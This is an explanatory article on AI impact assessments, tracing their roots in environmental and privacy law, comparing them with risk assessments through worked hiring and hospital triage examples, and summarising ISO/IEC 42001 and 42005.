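# AI Impact Assessments: What They Are For, What They Cover and How They Differ from Risk Assessments

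## What an impact assessment is and where it came from

An impact assessment is a documented process for working out how a planned action will affect people and their surroundings, while those in charge can still change the plan. Governments and companies have long carried them out for roads, pipelines, proposed regulations and databases of personal information. Since 2018 they have also begun to do so for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially those that affect hiring, lending, schooling or criminal justice.

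The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), the field's professional body, defines impact assessment as identifying the future consequences of a current or proposed action, and "impact" as the difference between what would happen with the action and what would happen without it. If a court adopts software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, for example, an assessor has to compare the people the software wrongly marks as dangerous with the people judges would have wrongly detained without it. A mediocre system can therefore look good if the existing procedure is bad.

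*Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, describes an impact assessment as a risk management tool for checking that an organisation has weighed an AI system's benefits and drawbacks before using it. The effort should grow with the stakes, so loan decisions should get more scrutiny than film recommendations. The organisation also has to write down its reasons, such as why it chose one training dataset over another.

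### The usual steps

Forms and laws differ, but most assessments follow similar steps. For example, a school district considering software to rate its teachers would first describe the system's purpose, the data it uses, the decisions that will depend on its scores and the people who will act on those scores. Staff would then list the people affected. These include teachers and also pupils, who won't use the software but would lose a teacher if the district dismissed one over a bad score. For each group, staff would try to foresee the good and bad effects. Principals might learn sooner which teachers need help, but a teacher with few pupils might get a score that swings from year to year by chance.

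The district next identifies mitigations, which are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. It might require a person to review every dismissal, or give teachers a way to appeal. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, and someone with authority has to decide whether to buy the software anyway, buy it with conditions or not buy it. The district then publishes or files the assessment and sets a date to review it.

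If assessors fail to list an affected group at the start, they will not foresee the effects on that group or plan how to mitigate them. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from road building. In Corpus Christi, Texas, the people who assessed a highway's environmental impact failed to anticipate that construction would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. Residents later reached a multi-million-dollar settlement with the Federal Highway Administration.

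The people who carry out an impact assessment often don't make the final decision. IAIA's *Be part of the global network of impact assessment experts* gives the example of a proposed pipeline. Specialists identify the pipeline's effects, consult the public on how much each one matters, and propose changes and a monitoring plan. The project's leaders then decide whether to adopt these proposals. The finished assessment is binding only if a law attaches some consequence to it.

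### Risk assessment and the two meanings of risk

A risk assessment is a process for identifying what could go wrong, judging how likely and severe it is, and deciding whether that is acceptable. The International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), a general standard better known as ISO 31000, divides this process into identification, analysis and evaluation. Choosing what to do about a risk is a separate, later step called treatment.

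The word "risk" has two common meanings, and much confusion about these documents comes from switching between them. In most safety work, risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines the goal of risk assessment in these terms and describes using the result to rank risks and to find out whether one of them crosses a threshold that calls for action.

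A simple way to combine likelihood and severity is to score each from one to five and multiply the scores. A result of 15 can then mean a moderate chance of catastrophe (three times five) or a near-certain harm of medium size (five times three). An illustrative risk register in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives a rating of 15 to two quite different events: a catastrophic cyberattack by outsiders who misuse a model, and a state's theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Such ratings are useful for deciding which risks to look at first, but they contain no information about who would be harmed.

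ISO 31000 defines risk more widely, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". According to a note in the standard, an effect is a deviation from the expected outcome and can be positive, negative or both. If a bank expects 3 per cent of its borrowers to default under a new lending model, default rates of 2 per cent and 4 per cent are both effects, and a risk assessment under the standard could record the opportunity as well as the threat.

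ISO 31000 defines risk in relation to somebody's objectives, and it offers guidance on the risks that organisations face. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses counts if fair treatment is one of the bank's objectives, or if the mistake could lead to a fine or a lost customer. The standard does include outsiders, since it defines a stakeholder as anyone a decision can affect, among others. Still, a bank could follow it carefully and learn little about the applicant. When the Bipartisan Policy Center contrasts the two kinds of assessment and asks "for whom could it fail?", it assumes the narrower meaning of risk, in which risk is always bad.

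### Before deployment, and again after it

An assessment is ex ante if it examines potential effects before an action, and ex post if it examines actual effects afterwards. AI impact assessments start ex ante and continue through the system's life cycle, from data gathering and development to deployment and monitoring. The Bipartisan Policy Center supports starting early on moral as well as practical grounds, because doing so puts the burden on organisations to prevent harm instead of waiting for injured people to invoke their rights.

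An early assessment is a forecast, though, and much of its accuracy depends on factors outside the software. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes testing a system at three layers: its capabilities, its interaction with people, and its effects on wider society. In the paper's example of misinformation, a laboratory test can measure how often a system produces false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who uses the system and how clearly the application labels its output. Any damage to public trust also depends on norms about sharing information and the strength of fact-checking institutions.

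Assessments are repeated because some of those facts do not exist before release, and others change later, when a deployer puts the system to a new use or the provider updates the model. Reisman and colleagues suggested that agencies might renew each assessment every two years, with a lighter update if neither the system nor its setting had changed much.

### How an audit differs

In an audit, someone examines a system or an organisation against evidence and reports what they find. The auditor must be independent of the team under examination, and an outsider is more independent than an employee. The Bipartisan Policy Center says the main difference from an impact assessment is that an organisation can assess itself, but an audit brings in a third party. That is too simple, because many large organisations employ internal auditors, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal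 audit function* applies that arrangement to the companies that build the most capable models.

Timing and evidence distinguish impact assessments from audits more reliably. An impact assessment can begin when a system is only a proposal, using design documents, consultation and informed guesses, while an auditor needs something to inspect. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of governance frameworks, describes algorithmic audits as analyses of datasets, modelling processes and real-world outcomes to look for discrimination. The Bipartisan Policy Center divides audits into those that examine the rationale for using a system (functionality audits), its source code (code audits) and the effects of its outputs (impact audits).

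Impact audits overlap with ex post impact assessments, and sometimes the two are indistinguishable. *Impact Matters!* (2026) presents a method for auditing how AI projects affect sustainability and the public interest. Its developers matched their criteria to the stages of the life cycle and carried out a trial audit of an AI project at their own institution. The result could fairly be called an impact assessment. An audit can also follow an impact assessment. Weidinger and colleagues note that an audit may cover an organisation's governance and existing documents. If those documents include an impact assessment, the auditor can compare its forecast with what happened.

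### From environmental law to privacy and human rights

The Bipartisan Policy Center traces impact assessments to studies of the economic and administrative effects of proposed regulations. But proposals for AI impact assessments took their form mostly from American environmental law. Behimer and Courchesne recount in *NEPA Without CEQ* that Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 1969 with overwhelming support in both chambers, and President Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970.

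The Act requires a "detailed statement", now known as an environmental impact statement, for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. Under the U.S. Code, the statement must cover the reasonably foreseeable effects, the harms that would be unavoidable if the project went ahead, the alternatives, the relation between short-term use of the environment and its long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources. A 2023 amendment added the environmental harm of doing nothing to the provision on alternatives. The agency must consult other agencies with relevant expertise, and it makes the statement and their comments available to the public.

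The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) does not oblige an agency to choose the least harmful option. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) calls the process "purely procedural" and describes a Supreme Court ruling of May 2025 that confirmed this. A federal board had approved about 85 miles of railway in Utah, mainly for carrying crude oil, without studying in detail the extra drilling at one end or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast at the other. An appeals court found the board's environmental impact statement inadequate. All eight justices who took part disagreed, and the majority held that an agency may leave out the effects of separate projects that are remote in time and place. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that NEPA is "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in E&E News' *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews*.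 Assessors of AI face the same problem of scope, since a hiring tool affects the applicant, the applicant's family and every other employer that buys the tool.

Reisman and colleagues conceded that NEPA had not solved environmental degradation, but they credited it with informing the public and making agencies more sensitive to environmental values. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* (2026) recalls that by 1978 the White House council responsible for the Act was complaining that the impact statement had tended to become "an end in itself". *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) concludes from the same history that how a law structures relationships of accountability matters more than what it requires the report to contain. Developers had long placed harmful projects in poor communities where the environment was already degraded. Lawsuits and public anger over environmental racism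 led to an executive order that widened the inquiry by telling agencies to take environmental justice into account.

Privacy law adopted the same form. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when it plans to process personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights. An organisation that finds a high risk must consult the data protection authority. The EU AI Act later linked the DPIA to its own fundamental rights impact assessment. Seattle has a local impact assessment for surveillance technology, in which city agencies disclose their tools and report how they plan to use them.

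Companies began using impact assessments to examine their effects on human rights. The United Nations set out the approach in its 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and Facebook and Google have since commissioned human rights assessments of their platforms and products, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*. A company that commissions one is looking for harm to other people, whereas a risk assessment based on ISO 31000's definition of risk does not have to consider such harm.

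### The AI Now Institute's proposal for public agencies

The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, combined these strands in 2018. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) was a first outline of the proposal, written for a task force on automated decision systems that New York City was about to set up. Reisman and colleagues published the full proposal that April. By then, American agencies were using software to score defendants, direct police patrols and rate teachers, and few had any explicit duty to tell the public about it.

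Under the proposal, an agency would take four steps, in order, before committing to a system. It would publish its definition of an "automated decision system", disclose the systems it had or wanted, assess them for inaccuracy, bias and harm to communities, and explain how outside researchers would get access once a system was running, for instance within six months. The definition had to be broad enough to include software that assigns school places without also including spell-checkers. It also had to cover how people use a system as well as its code, because a judge who misreads a risk score can do as much damage as a flaw in the score.

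The assessment was to apply however the agency acquired the system. Reisman and colleagues had in mind the New Orleans police, who had received a platform from the data analysis company Palantir free of charge. Because the platform was free, it was less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. After reporters revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

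The public would have a larger role than in a DPIA. Reisman and colleagues criticised DPIAs because organisations do not share them with the public and outside researchers have no built-in right to review them. People would learn which systems affected them and could comment before the agency decided. Communities could suggest researchers they trusted and help choose the questions. People could go to an oversight body or a court if an agency hid a system, accepted a vendor's sweeping trade secrecy claims or wrote a deficient assessment.

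They could also contest whether the agency should use the system at all. The proposal's stated aim was to help communities determine "where – or if" such use was acceptable, and a successful challenge could stop the agency from using a system that did not benefit the people it affected. The agency would have to explain why the system would do those communities more good than harm.

This went well beyond NEPA, which allows an agency to cause a harm once it has properly studied it. Reisman and colleagues feared that without such a power the assessment would become a formality for agencies. They also saw that outside review could burden researchers and communities with unpaid work, and suggested public funding for auditors or an independent body modeled on an inspector general. They did not say how much benefit, or to which of the affected people, a court should require before letting a system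 run.

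## The claim that impact assessments start from AI's benefits and risk assessments from its dangers

Reisman and colleagues expected an agency to explain why a system would do communities more good than harm. The Bipartisan Policy Center treats that kind of weighing as the difference between an impact assessment and a risk assessment. In its account, risk assessors assume that AI is "inherently risky and leads to negative outcomes", so they search for threats and vulnerabilities. Impact assessors take "a more positive slant" and consider a system's benefits as well as its risks. They also ask "for whom could it fail?"

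The Center did not date its explainer but almost certainly published it in 2022. The explainer describes a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, as "proposed", and NIST released the finished version in January 2023. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Comments to NTIA on AI Accountability* (2023) also date the four expert meetings behind the explainer to 2022. The explainer therefore predates most public use of chatbots, and its examples are mainly systems with one fixed job, such as deciding on loans.

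The Bipartisan Policy Center lists five shortcomings of impact assessments:

- Harms to dignity, fairness and privacy are hard to measure.
- An ethics board may apply the assessment rigorously while the business unit ignores it, or staff may consult it at deployment but not during design.
- Assessors may concentrate on the short term because the long term is so uncertain.
- Assessors may dwell on AI's downsides and neglect its benefits.
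- The work takes time and money.

The worry about neglected benefits complicates the Center's own distinction between impact and risk assessments. If assessors often overlook benefits, the "positive slant" describes what the Center wants them to do rather than what they usually do. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response to NIST on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk* (September 2022) acknowledges that impact assessments "tend to emphasize the risks and potential downsides", and recommends also using other methods to account for benefits.

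In comments that April, the Bipartisan Policy Center (2022) also pointed out that NIST's draft used the word "risk" inconsistently. The draft followed ISO in allowing for positive risks, yet stated that a system becomes less trustworthy as its risk rises, which can't be true if some risks are good. The Center asked NIST to define "impact" separately and explain how it relates to risk.

### A hiring tool assessed four ways

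The Center advises organisations to count benefits as well as harms, and to find out which people a system fails. An organisation can do one and ignore the other, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 job applications a year. Its recruiters make the wrong decision about 8 per cent of applicants, either rejecting people who could do the job or advancing people who couldn't. A screening tool would cut the error rate to 5 per cent. But 500 of the applicants are returning to work after several years of caring for relatives, and the tool was trained on the records of employees with unbroken careers. For these 500, the error rate would rise from 8 to 20 per cent.

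The employer can count harms alone or compare the tool with its recruiters, and it can look at all applicants together or split them by group. That makes four possible assessments:

| | All 10,000 applicants together | Split by group |
|---|---|---|
| **Harms only** | 500 wrong decisions (5%) | 100 wrong decisions about returning carers (20%) and 400 about the other 9,500 applicants (4.2%) |
| **Compared with the recruiters** | 300 fewer wrong decisions (800 falls to 500) | 60 more about returning carers (40 rises to 100) and 360 fewer about everyone else (760 falls to 400) |

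If the employer tolerates an error rate of up to 6 per cent, the tool will pass a risk assessment that uses only the total. It will also pass an impact assessment that uses only the total, with a more favourable result because that assessment will show 300 fewer mistakes. Neither assessment will show any problem for the carers.

Once the employer splits the figures, both kinds of assessment reveal the problem. A risk assessor would record that the tool misjudges one returning carer in five, more than three times the employer's limit, while an impact assessor would record that mistakes about carers rise from 40 to 100. Both findings concern the same 100 people, so the question "for whom could it fail?" belongs as much to a careful risk assessment as to an impact assessment.

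The comparison with the recruiters is still useful, because it can show when rejecting a tool would lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose the recruiters had been misjudging 30 per cent of returning carers, or 150 people a year. The tool's 20 per cent error rate would then be an improvement for the carers too. An employer that looked only at harms would still reject the tool for exceeding its limit, and 50 more carers a year would get the wrong decision than with the tool.

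A danger of weighing benefits is that the employer in the original figures might treat 360 fewer mistakes about other applicants as making up for 60 more about carers, who get none of the gain. A fixed limit on the error rate for each group would rule out that trade. Whether the trade is ever acceptable is a moral question that doesn't depend on whether the document is called an impact assessment or a risk assessment.

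The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Six Takeaways from Experts on AI Impact Assessments* describes a similar problem in health care. A company wants to find the patients most likely to end up in an emergency room and give them extra care. It estimates medical need from past health spending. Patients of colour may spend less than other patients who are equally ill, so the system may pass over them. The Center concludes that a company that tests only for accuracy will miss such biases.

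### Where other researchers draw the line

*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) defines an impact assessment as covering the positive or negative consequences of existing and planned projects, and a risk assessment as covering only the potential negative consequences of planned ones. Limiting risk assessments to planned projects is hard to defend, because an employer already using a hiring tool can sensibly ask what might go wrong for next year's applicants.

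Tan and colleagues offer more useful evidence about whose losses people count. Software developers have long assessed risk from the point of view of the organisation that builds the system. In one list of twelve software risks that Tan and colleagues examined, only safety concerned the software's effect on users, society or the environment. In another list of 64, only two concerned users. An employer that worked from such a list could examine delays, costs and maintenance thoroughly without learning anything about the system's effect on returning carers. This history helps to explain why researchers in AI ethics called for impact assessments.

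But Tan and colleagues thought risk assessments could be broader, and designed a framework that covers affected people. Assessors using it consider whether a system affects children, disabled people or ethnic minorities, whether people can opt out, and whether the system widens an existing gap in power. The framework also connects harms to their causes. "First-order" risks come from design choices, such as the training data, and lead to "second-order" risks in the world, such as discrimination. In the hiring example, an impact assessment might record 100 misjudged carers, and a risk assessment of this kind would trace the mistakes to the records of employees with unbroken careers. The employer needs to know the cause to fix the tool.

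Tan and colleagues include positive effects in their definition, but they describe the algorithmic impact assessments of their day as identifying negative consequences, mainly discrimination.

Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, writes that law in general, and EU digital law in particular, does not distinguish between risk and impact. He cites, for example, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which uses "risk" and "adverse impact" together as a single idea. Mantelero makes the point in a footnote and supports it with a couple of international texts, so it is an expert's observation and not the result of a survey. Still, it means a company can't work out its legal duties from the title of an assessment.

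Mantelero gives two more examples that don't fit the Center's distinction. Human rights impact assessments deal by definition with a project's adverse effects on people's rights. NIST's finished framework has "risk" in its title but offers ways to "identify opportunities to maximize positive impacts".

Benefits still matter in EU law, but much of the weighing happens before any company starts its assessment. Mantelero argues that the legislators who wrote the AI Act accepted some side effects for individuals and society in return for the future benefits of investment in AI. They then confined most of the Act's duties to a closed list of high-risk uses. A deployer whose use of AI is on the list does its assessment within limits that already reflect a judgement about AI's benefits.

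*Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (Corrêa, Santos and colleagues, 2024) proposes a third division, in which risk is the likelihood of harm, judged beforehand, and impact is the actual damage or benefit, judged afterwards. Before the employer installs its hiring tool, the chance that it will misjudge carers is a risk. The harm to the 100 carers it has misjudged a year later is an impact.

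That distinction between the two nouns is clear, but it doesn't apply to the two kinds of assessment, because most impact assessments begin while a system is still being planned, before it has had any effects. Corrêa and colleagues concede that people often use the terms interchangeably. They chose "impact" for their method because it covers both possible problems and actual consequences, and because "risk assessment" might suggest that the work ends before the system is in use.

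Their method also leaves little room for benefits. Developers answer questionnaires on privacy, the protection of children, discrimination and consumer rights, based on Brazilian law. Each answer raises the system's impact score, leaves it unchanged or, if the developer has put a mitigation in place, lowers it. A high score is bad, and a developer can't reduce it by showing that the system benefits people. The hiring tool might get a lower score because a person reviews its rejections, but not because it makes 300 fewer mistakes. Corrêa and colleagues want an independent ethics board, not the score, to decide what should happen to a system, so the board could still consider benefits later.

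### What 38 assessment schemes contain

The Center's claim is partly about what impact assessments contain, so it can be checked against the documents that explain how to do one. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) carried out the first such review. Between January and June 2021, they searched four academic databases and found 122 documents after removing duplicates. They then checked the top 50 results from each of three search engines, followed up references, and asked 242 organisations and eight mailing lists for anything they had missed.

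These searches brought the total to 181 documents. The team discarded about three-quarters of them, mostly because they were about using AI to carry out another kind of assessment, such as an environmental one, or discussed AI impact assessments without explaining how to do one. After closer reading, 38 schemes remained, including the AI Now Institute's 2018 proposal. Universities produced 16 of the schemes, public bodies nine, civil society organisations five, companies or industry groups five, and standards or professional bodies three.

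Stahl and colleagues expected an impact assessment to address eight topics: its purpose, scope, issues, organisational context, timeframe, methods, transparency and challenges. They first tested how consistently different readers marked passages in two of the schemes, and found fair to excellent agreement. They then marked 3,975 passages under these topics and their subdivisions. Because the review covers instructions rather than completed assessments, it can show what the designers of a scheme wanted assessors to consider, but not what the assessors wrote.

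The designers gave several purposes for impact assessments, including safeguarding AI's benefits, understanding its effects, judging whether a system is acceptable and promoting trustworthy AI. Many described the work as risk management, or as a way to estimate, analyse and reduce risk. This makes it difficult to treat impact assessment and risk assessment as opposing outlooks.

Most schemes set their scope by technology, by field of use or by particular uses that their designers considered troubling, such as facial recognition for surveillance. Human rights were the most common concern. Many schemes also covered bias, fairness and privacy, but fewer dealt with safety or security. Only three of the schemes that Stahl and colleagues cite covered environmental effects, and one or two mentioned jobs. Only one distinguished short-, medium- and long-term risks, which supports the Center's complaint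 about short-sightedness.

Stahl and colleagues do not report how many of the 38 schemes ask assessors about a system's benefits. They labelled some passages "benefits", but their findings under that label concern the advantages of carrying out an assessment, such as better governance or a competitive edge. Their closest evidence is that most of the documents open with AI's benefits, set the downsides against them, and present the assessment as a way to keep the benefits while managing the risks.

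This partly supports the Center. The "positive slant" is plain in the introductions but much harder to find in the questions that follow, which, according to the review, cover such matters as data protection, data quality, fairness, explainability and transparency. Stahl and colleagues found a scheme from the UK's Government Digital Service that has assessors define the expected benefits during preparation. Their own model procedure also begins with the system's "intended benefits", then moves on to rights violations, safety, environmental damage and other possible problems. An employer that followed it would first state that the hiring tool saves time and reduces mistakes, then spend most of its effort looking for harm. The stated benefits would remain unproven unless somebody tested them as hard as the harms.

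Stahl and colleagues consider the positive slant a weakness and call it "techno-optimist", meaning that it rests on a belief that AI is fundamentally good for society. If assessors start from that belief, their task is to make a system acceptable, and they may never ask whether people would be better off without it. The AI Now Institute wanted communities to be able to ask that question. The Center worries that assessors undervalue benefits, while Stahl and colleagues fear that they take benefits for granted. Both can be right about the same document if the assessors praise AI at the start but never measure its benefits.

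The review also weakens the idea that impact assessments always put affected people first. Stahl and colleagues describe two extreme motives for doing one. An organisation may want to respect human rights for their own sake, or it may see ethical problems as threats to itself to manage. The two motives conflict when a system endangers people's rights without likely consequences for the organisation. Stahl and colleagues found that, in practice, the choice of method does not clearly show which motive lies behind an assessment.

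### Later reviews and newer forms

Stahl and colleagues stopped collecting documents for their review of impact assessments in September 2021. Later reviews do not provide the missing count of schemes that include questions about benefits, but they show how loosely people use the terms "impact assessment" and "risk assessment". *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment* (2023) surveyed frameworks for AI risk assessment, including several with "impact assessment" in their titles, among them Microsoft's template and one from ECP, a Dutch technology platform. Stahl and colleagues had also included an ECP scheme, so the two reviews covered some of the same material.

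The Responsible AI Lab's *A Framework for Evaluating AI Risks and Benefits* (2026) addresses benefits more directly. The lab, part of an American civil rights organisation called the National Fair Housing Alliance, examined a few schemes, including an international standard and government assessments from Canada and Ontario. It concluded that such schemes focus on identifying risks and do too little to measure benefits. Organisations therefore struggle to tell whether a system improves on what they already do. The lab also criticised the schemes for leaving out affected people and for relying on general questions instead of testing for unequal outcomes between groups.

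The selection was small, and the Responsible AI Lab was introducing its own product, a 60-question assessment that scores benefits as well as risks. Still, its complaint that impact assessments neglect benefits matches what the Center had told NIST in 2022, although one is a think tank concerned about innovation and the other a civil rights group concerned about discrimination.

Some recent forms of impact assessment include benefits. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, as summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, tells governments to introduce impact assessments that identify "benefits, concerns and risks". The Australian Government's *Understand your impact*, a short checklist for organisations, tells them to consider what could go wrong, who benefits and who may be disadvantaged. They then judge how serious each effect could be and, in a step called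 "Assess the risks", how likely it is. The risk assessment is therefore one stage of the impact assessment. The checklist also advises organisations to build the whole exercise into their existing risk assessment process.

Forms that mention benefits differ in how much evidence they require. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to suggest one benefit of a proposed system in fewer than ten words. The suggestion may help a team think of benefits, but it is not evidence that the system would provide them.

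*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) sets a far higher standard, calling for evidence that a system outperforms existing practice and other alternatives, and that its positive effects outweigh its negative ones. Assessors must also consider how those effects are distributed and change over time. The hiring tool would compare well with the recruiters, but the employer would have to account for its effects on the carers before anyone could decide whether the good outweighs the bad.

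### What holds as a matter of definition

An impact in IAIA's sense can be an improvement on what would have happened anyway, so assessors who adopt that definition have to look for benefits, but they don't have to take a positive view of AI. Stahl and colleagues cite the example of a study of a parole board that had begun to use machine learning forecasts. The researcher asked three questions, each of which could have had a welcome or unwelcome answer: whether the board released a different proportion of prisoners, whether it released different kinds of prisoners, and whether the forecasts affected arrests after release.

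In safety work, a risk usually means a possible harm, so a risk assessor doesn't have to record benefits. The Center is right about that, although this difference between risk and impact assessments disappears under ISO 31000's wider definition of risk. But someone can assess AI's risks without believing that AI is inherently risky. A fire inspector doesn't assume that a building will burn down, and may well conclude that the danger is negligible.

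Assessors have to ask "for whom could it fail?" in an impact assessment, but not in a risk assessment. A company can carry out a risk assessment purely to protect itself, and the software industry did so for decades. An impact assessment is about effects on people and their surroundings, so it must cover people outside the company. In the hiring example, a risk assessor who split the figures by group could report only the 100 misjudged carers. An impact assessor would also need to report the 40 whom the recruiters were already misjudging, because the tool's impact on carers is the difference between the two numbers.

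## International standards that ask for both assessments

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish voluntary standards on AI. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to carry out a risk assessment and a separate impact assessment. Its drafters distinguished the two mainly by whose interests come first. A risk assessment starts from the organisation's own objectives, while an impact assessment starts from the individuals, groups and societies that a system affects.

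ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). An annex to the standard lists measures, called controls, that organisations can use to manage risk. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls, four of which concern impact assessment.

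### Two assessments in one management system

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the hospital must first set objectives for its use of AI, such as treating every patient within four hours, and criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. In the risk assessment, staff identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". They assess each risk's consequences and, where applicable, its likelihood, then compare the results with the criteria and decide which risks to deal with first.

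ISO/IEC 42001 uses the word "aid" because risk in the standard can be positive or negative, as in ISO 31000. But under a note in the standard, each organisation is to adopt a view of risk that suits its context, and may borrow a definition from its sector. Whether a risk assessment covers benefits therefore depends partly on the organisation. A hospital, for example, could choose the narrower meaning common in safety work and count only harms.

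In the impact assessment, the hospital must determine how the tool's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must also consider the technical and social setting and the laws that apply there. The assessment does not cover the hospital's own gains and losses.

The risk assessment also includes consequences for individuals and societies outside the organisation, but staff assess these only after they have identified something that could affect the hospital's objectives. As under ISO 31000, they could follow the procedure correctly and never record a harm to patients that affects none of those objectives.

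The standard closes this gap by linking the two assessments. The hospital must consider the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment, and a note suggests using them to work out the consequences of each risk. The hospital then chooses its mitigations, and designated managers decide at the end of the risk process whether to approve the plan and accept the residual risk. They must consider what the impact assessment found about patients, but they remain free to go ahead.

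The two assessments use nearly the same methods. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition's guidance on impact assessment suggests the same steps as ISO 31000, from identification to treatment. It suggests considering people's legal position, life opportunities, well-being and human rights, and the particular needs of children, disabled people, older people and workers. It also suggests recording both positive and negative impacts, so an organisation might ask whether AI could exclude people from loans and insurance or give more people access to them. Since both assessments can include good and bad effects, the standard gives little support to the idea that one is optimistic and the other pessimistic.

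The rules on timing differ slightly. The hospital must repeat both assessments at planned intervals or when there are significant changes, but the risk assessment rule covers changes that "are proposed or occur", while the impact assessment rule mentions only those that "are proposed to occur". Under a literal reading, the hospital would have to reassess its risks at once after an unplanned drop in the tool's accuracy, but could leave the impact assessment until the next scheduled date. This may be a drafting slip, but it would be an odd result for an assessment meant to protect patients.

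### Three entries for the same tool

A few invented entries show what the hospital would write in each assessment.

The first belongs only in the risk assessment. Two years into a five-year contract, the vendor stops supporting the tool and the hospital has to pay for a replacement. Nurses can sort patients by hand in the meantime, as they did before, so care does not change. The hospital loses money and misses its objective of a stable system.

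The second belongs in the impact assessment. The tool moves very sick patients forward in the queue, and people with sprained ankles wait 40 minutes longer on average. The hospital still treats everyone within four hours. An impact assessor would record a benefit to the very sick patients and a disadvantage to the people with sprained ankles. A risk assessor would have to consider that finding, but could reasonably conclude that it threatens none of the hospital's objectives and leave it out of the list of risks.

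The third belongs in both assessments. Each year, 200 patients over 75 arrive with a heart attack. Nurses have been wrongly ranking 20 of them as non-urgent, and trials suggest the tool would do this to 32. The impact assessor would report that treatment would start late for 12 more older patients a year. The risk assessor would use that figure to judge how severe the problem is, add the likely legal claims, and compare the error rate with the hospital's limit. If the limit is 10 per cent for any age group, the tool fails because its rate is 16 per cent.

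The hospital might then have a nurse recheck every patient over 75 whom the tool ranks as non-urgent. If the nurses catch 20 of the 32 mistakes, the residual risk is 12 mistakes, or 6 per cent, which is within the limit. The impact assessor would also have to revise the entry, because older patients would now face eight fewer mistakes a year than before the hospital bought the tool.

### ISO/IEC 42005, step by step

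ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment but contains only a few pages on how to do one. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) noted that there was still no consensus on what such assessments should contain or how organisations should report them. In May 2025, ISO and IEC published detailed guidance in ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*.

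The free preview of the published edition contains only the contents list and introductory pages. ISO/IEC's final draft (January 2025) is public as far as the clause on responsibilities, though its wording may differ from the published text. The main public sources for the later clauses are *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the international law firm CMS, and the list of headings in Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2025), an identical Australian edition.

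The final draft defines an AI system impact assessment as a formal, documented process in which an organisation considers a system's impacts on individuals, groups and societies. The definition in ISO/IEC 42001 is stronger because it has the organisation identify, evaluate and address those impacts. The organisation may be developing, providing or using the system, so the hospital and its vendor could each assess the same tool.

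ISO recommends assessments throughout the life cycle, from design to monitoring after release. The final draft lists changes that should make an organisation consider a new assessment, including changes to the system's intended use, users, data, performance, surroundings, applicable laws and customers' expectations. If the hospital wanted to use its tool on children for the first time, it would reassess before making the change.

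Under the final draft, an organisation can limit full assessments to systems it considers high-risk, provided it documents what "high-risk" means and what triggers an assessment. It can screen the rest with a shorter version. This saves effort on low-risk systems such as spell-checkers, but an organisation that defines "high-risk" narrowly would assess few systems in full.

An assessment can cover a whole system or one component. The final draft warns that changing a component can alter the effects of the whole. If the vendor replaced only the part of the tool that reads nurses' notes, for example, the hospital might still have to recheck the rankings. The organisation also assigns responsibility for contacting people who can contribute, such as engineers, lawyers, sales staff and labour representatives.

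**Thresholds.** The final draft defines a "sensitive use" as one that can have a significant adverse impact on people or societies, and a "restricted use" as one that laws, contracts or an organisation's own policies constrain. According to CMS, the organisation sets thresholds for both, drawing on legal requirements, ethical frameworks, stakeholders' expectations and the state of the art. It must also decide how to respond when a use crosses a threshold, for example by referring it to senior managers. Only possible harm makes a use sensitive, so large potential benefits neither trigger extra scrutiny nor exempt a dangerous tool from it.

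**The system and the people it affects.** Assessors describe the tool, its purpose, data and models, and where people will use it, including the local languages. They then identify the people it affects directly and other interested parties. CMS's summary includes consulting users, vulnerable groups and people affected indirectly. In the hospital, the tool affects patients directly even though they don't use it, and it indirectly affects a relative who takes time off work to care for a patient. The final draft also counts anyone who believes a decision affects them, so the hospital could not dismiss a worried patient group just because it disagreed with their concerns.

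Assessors estimate the size and likelihood of each benefit and harm, and record how different aims interact. A hospital might find, for example, that collecting patients' ethnicity helps it test for discrimination but exposes more private information.

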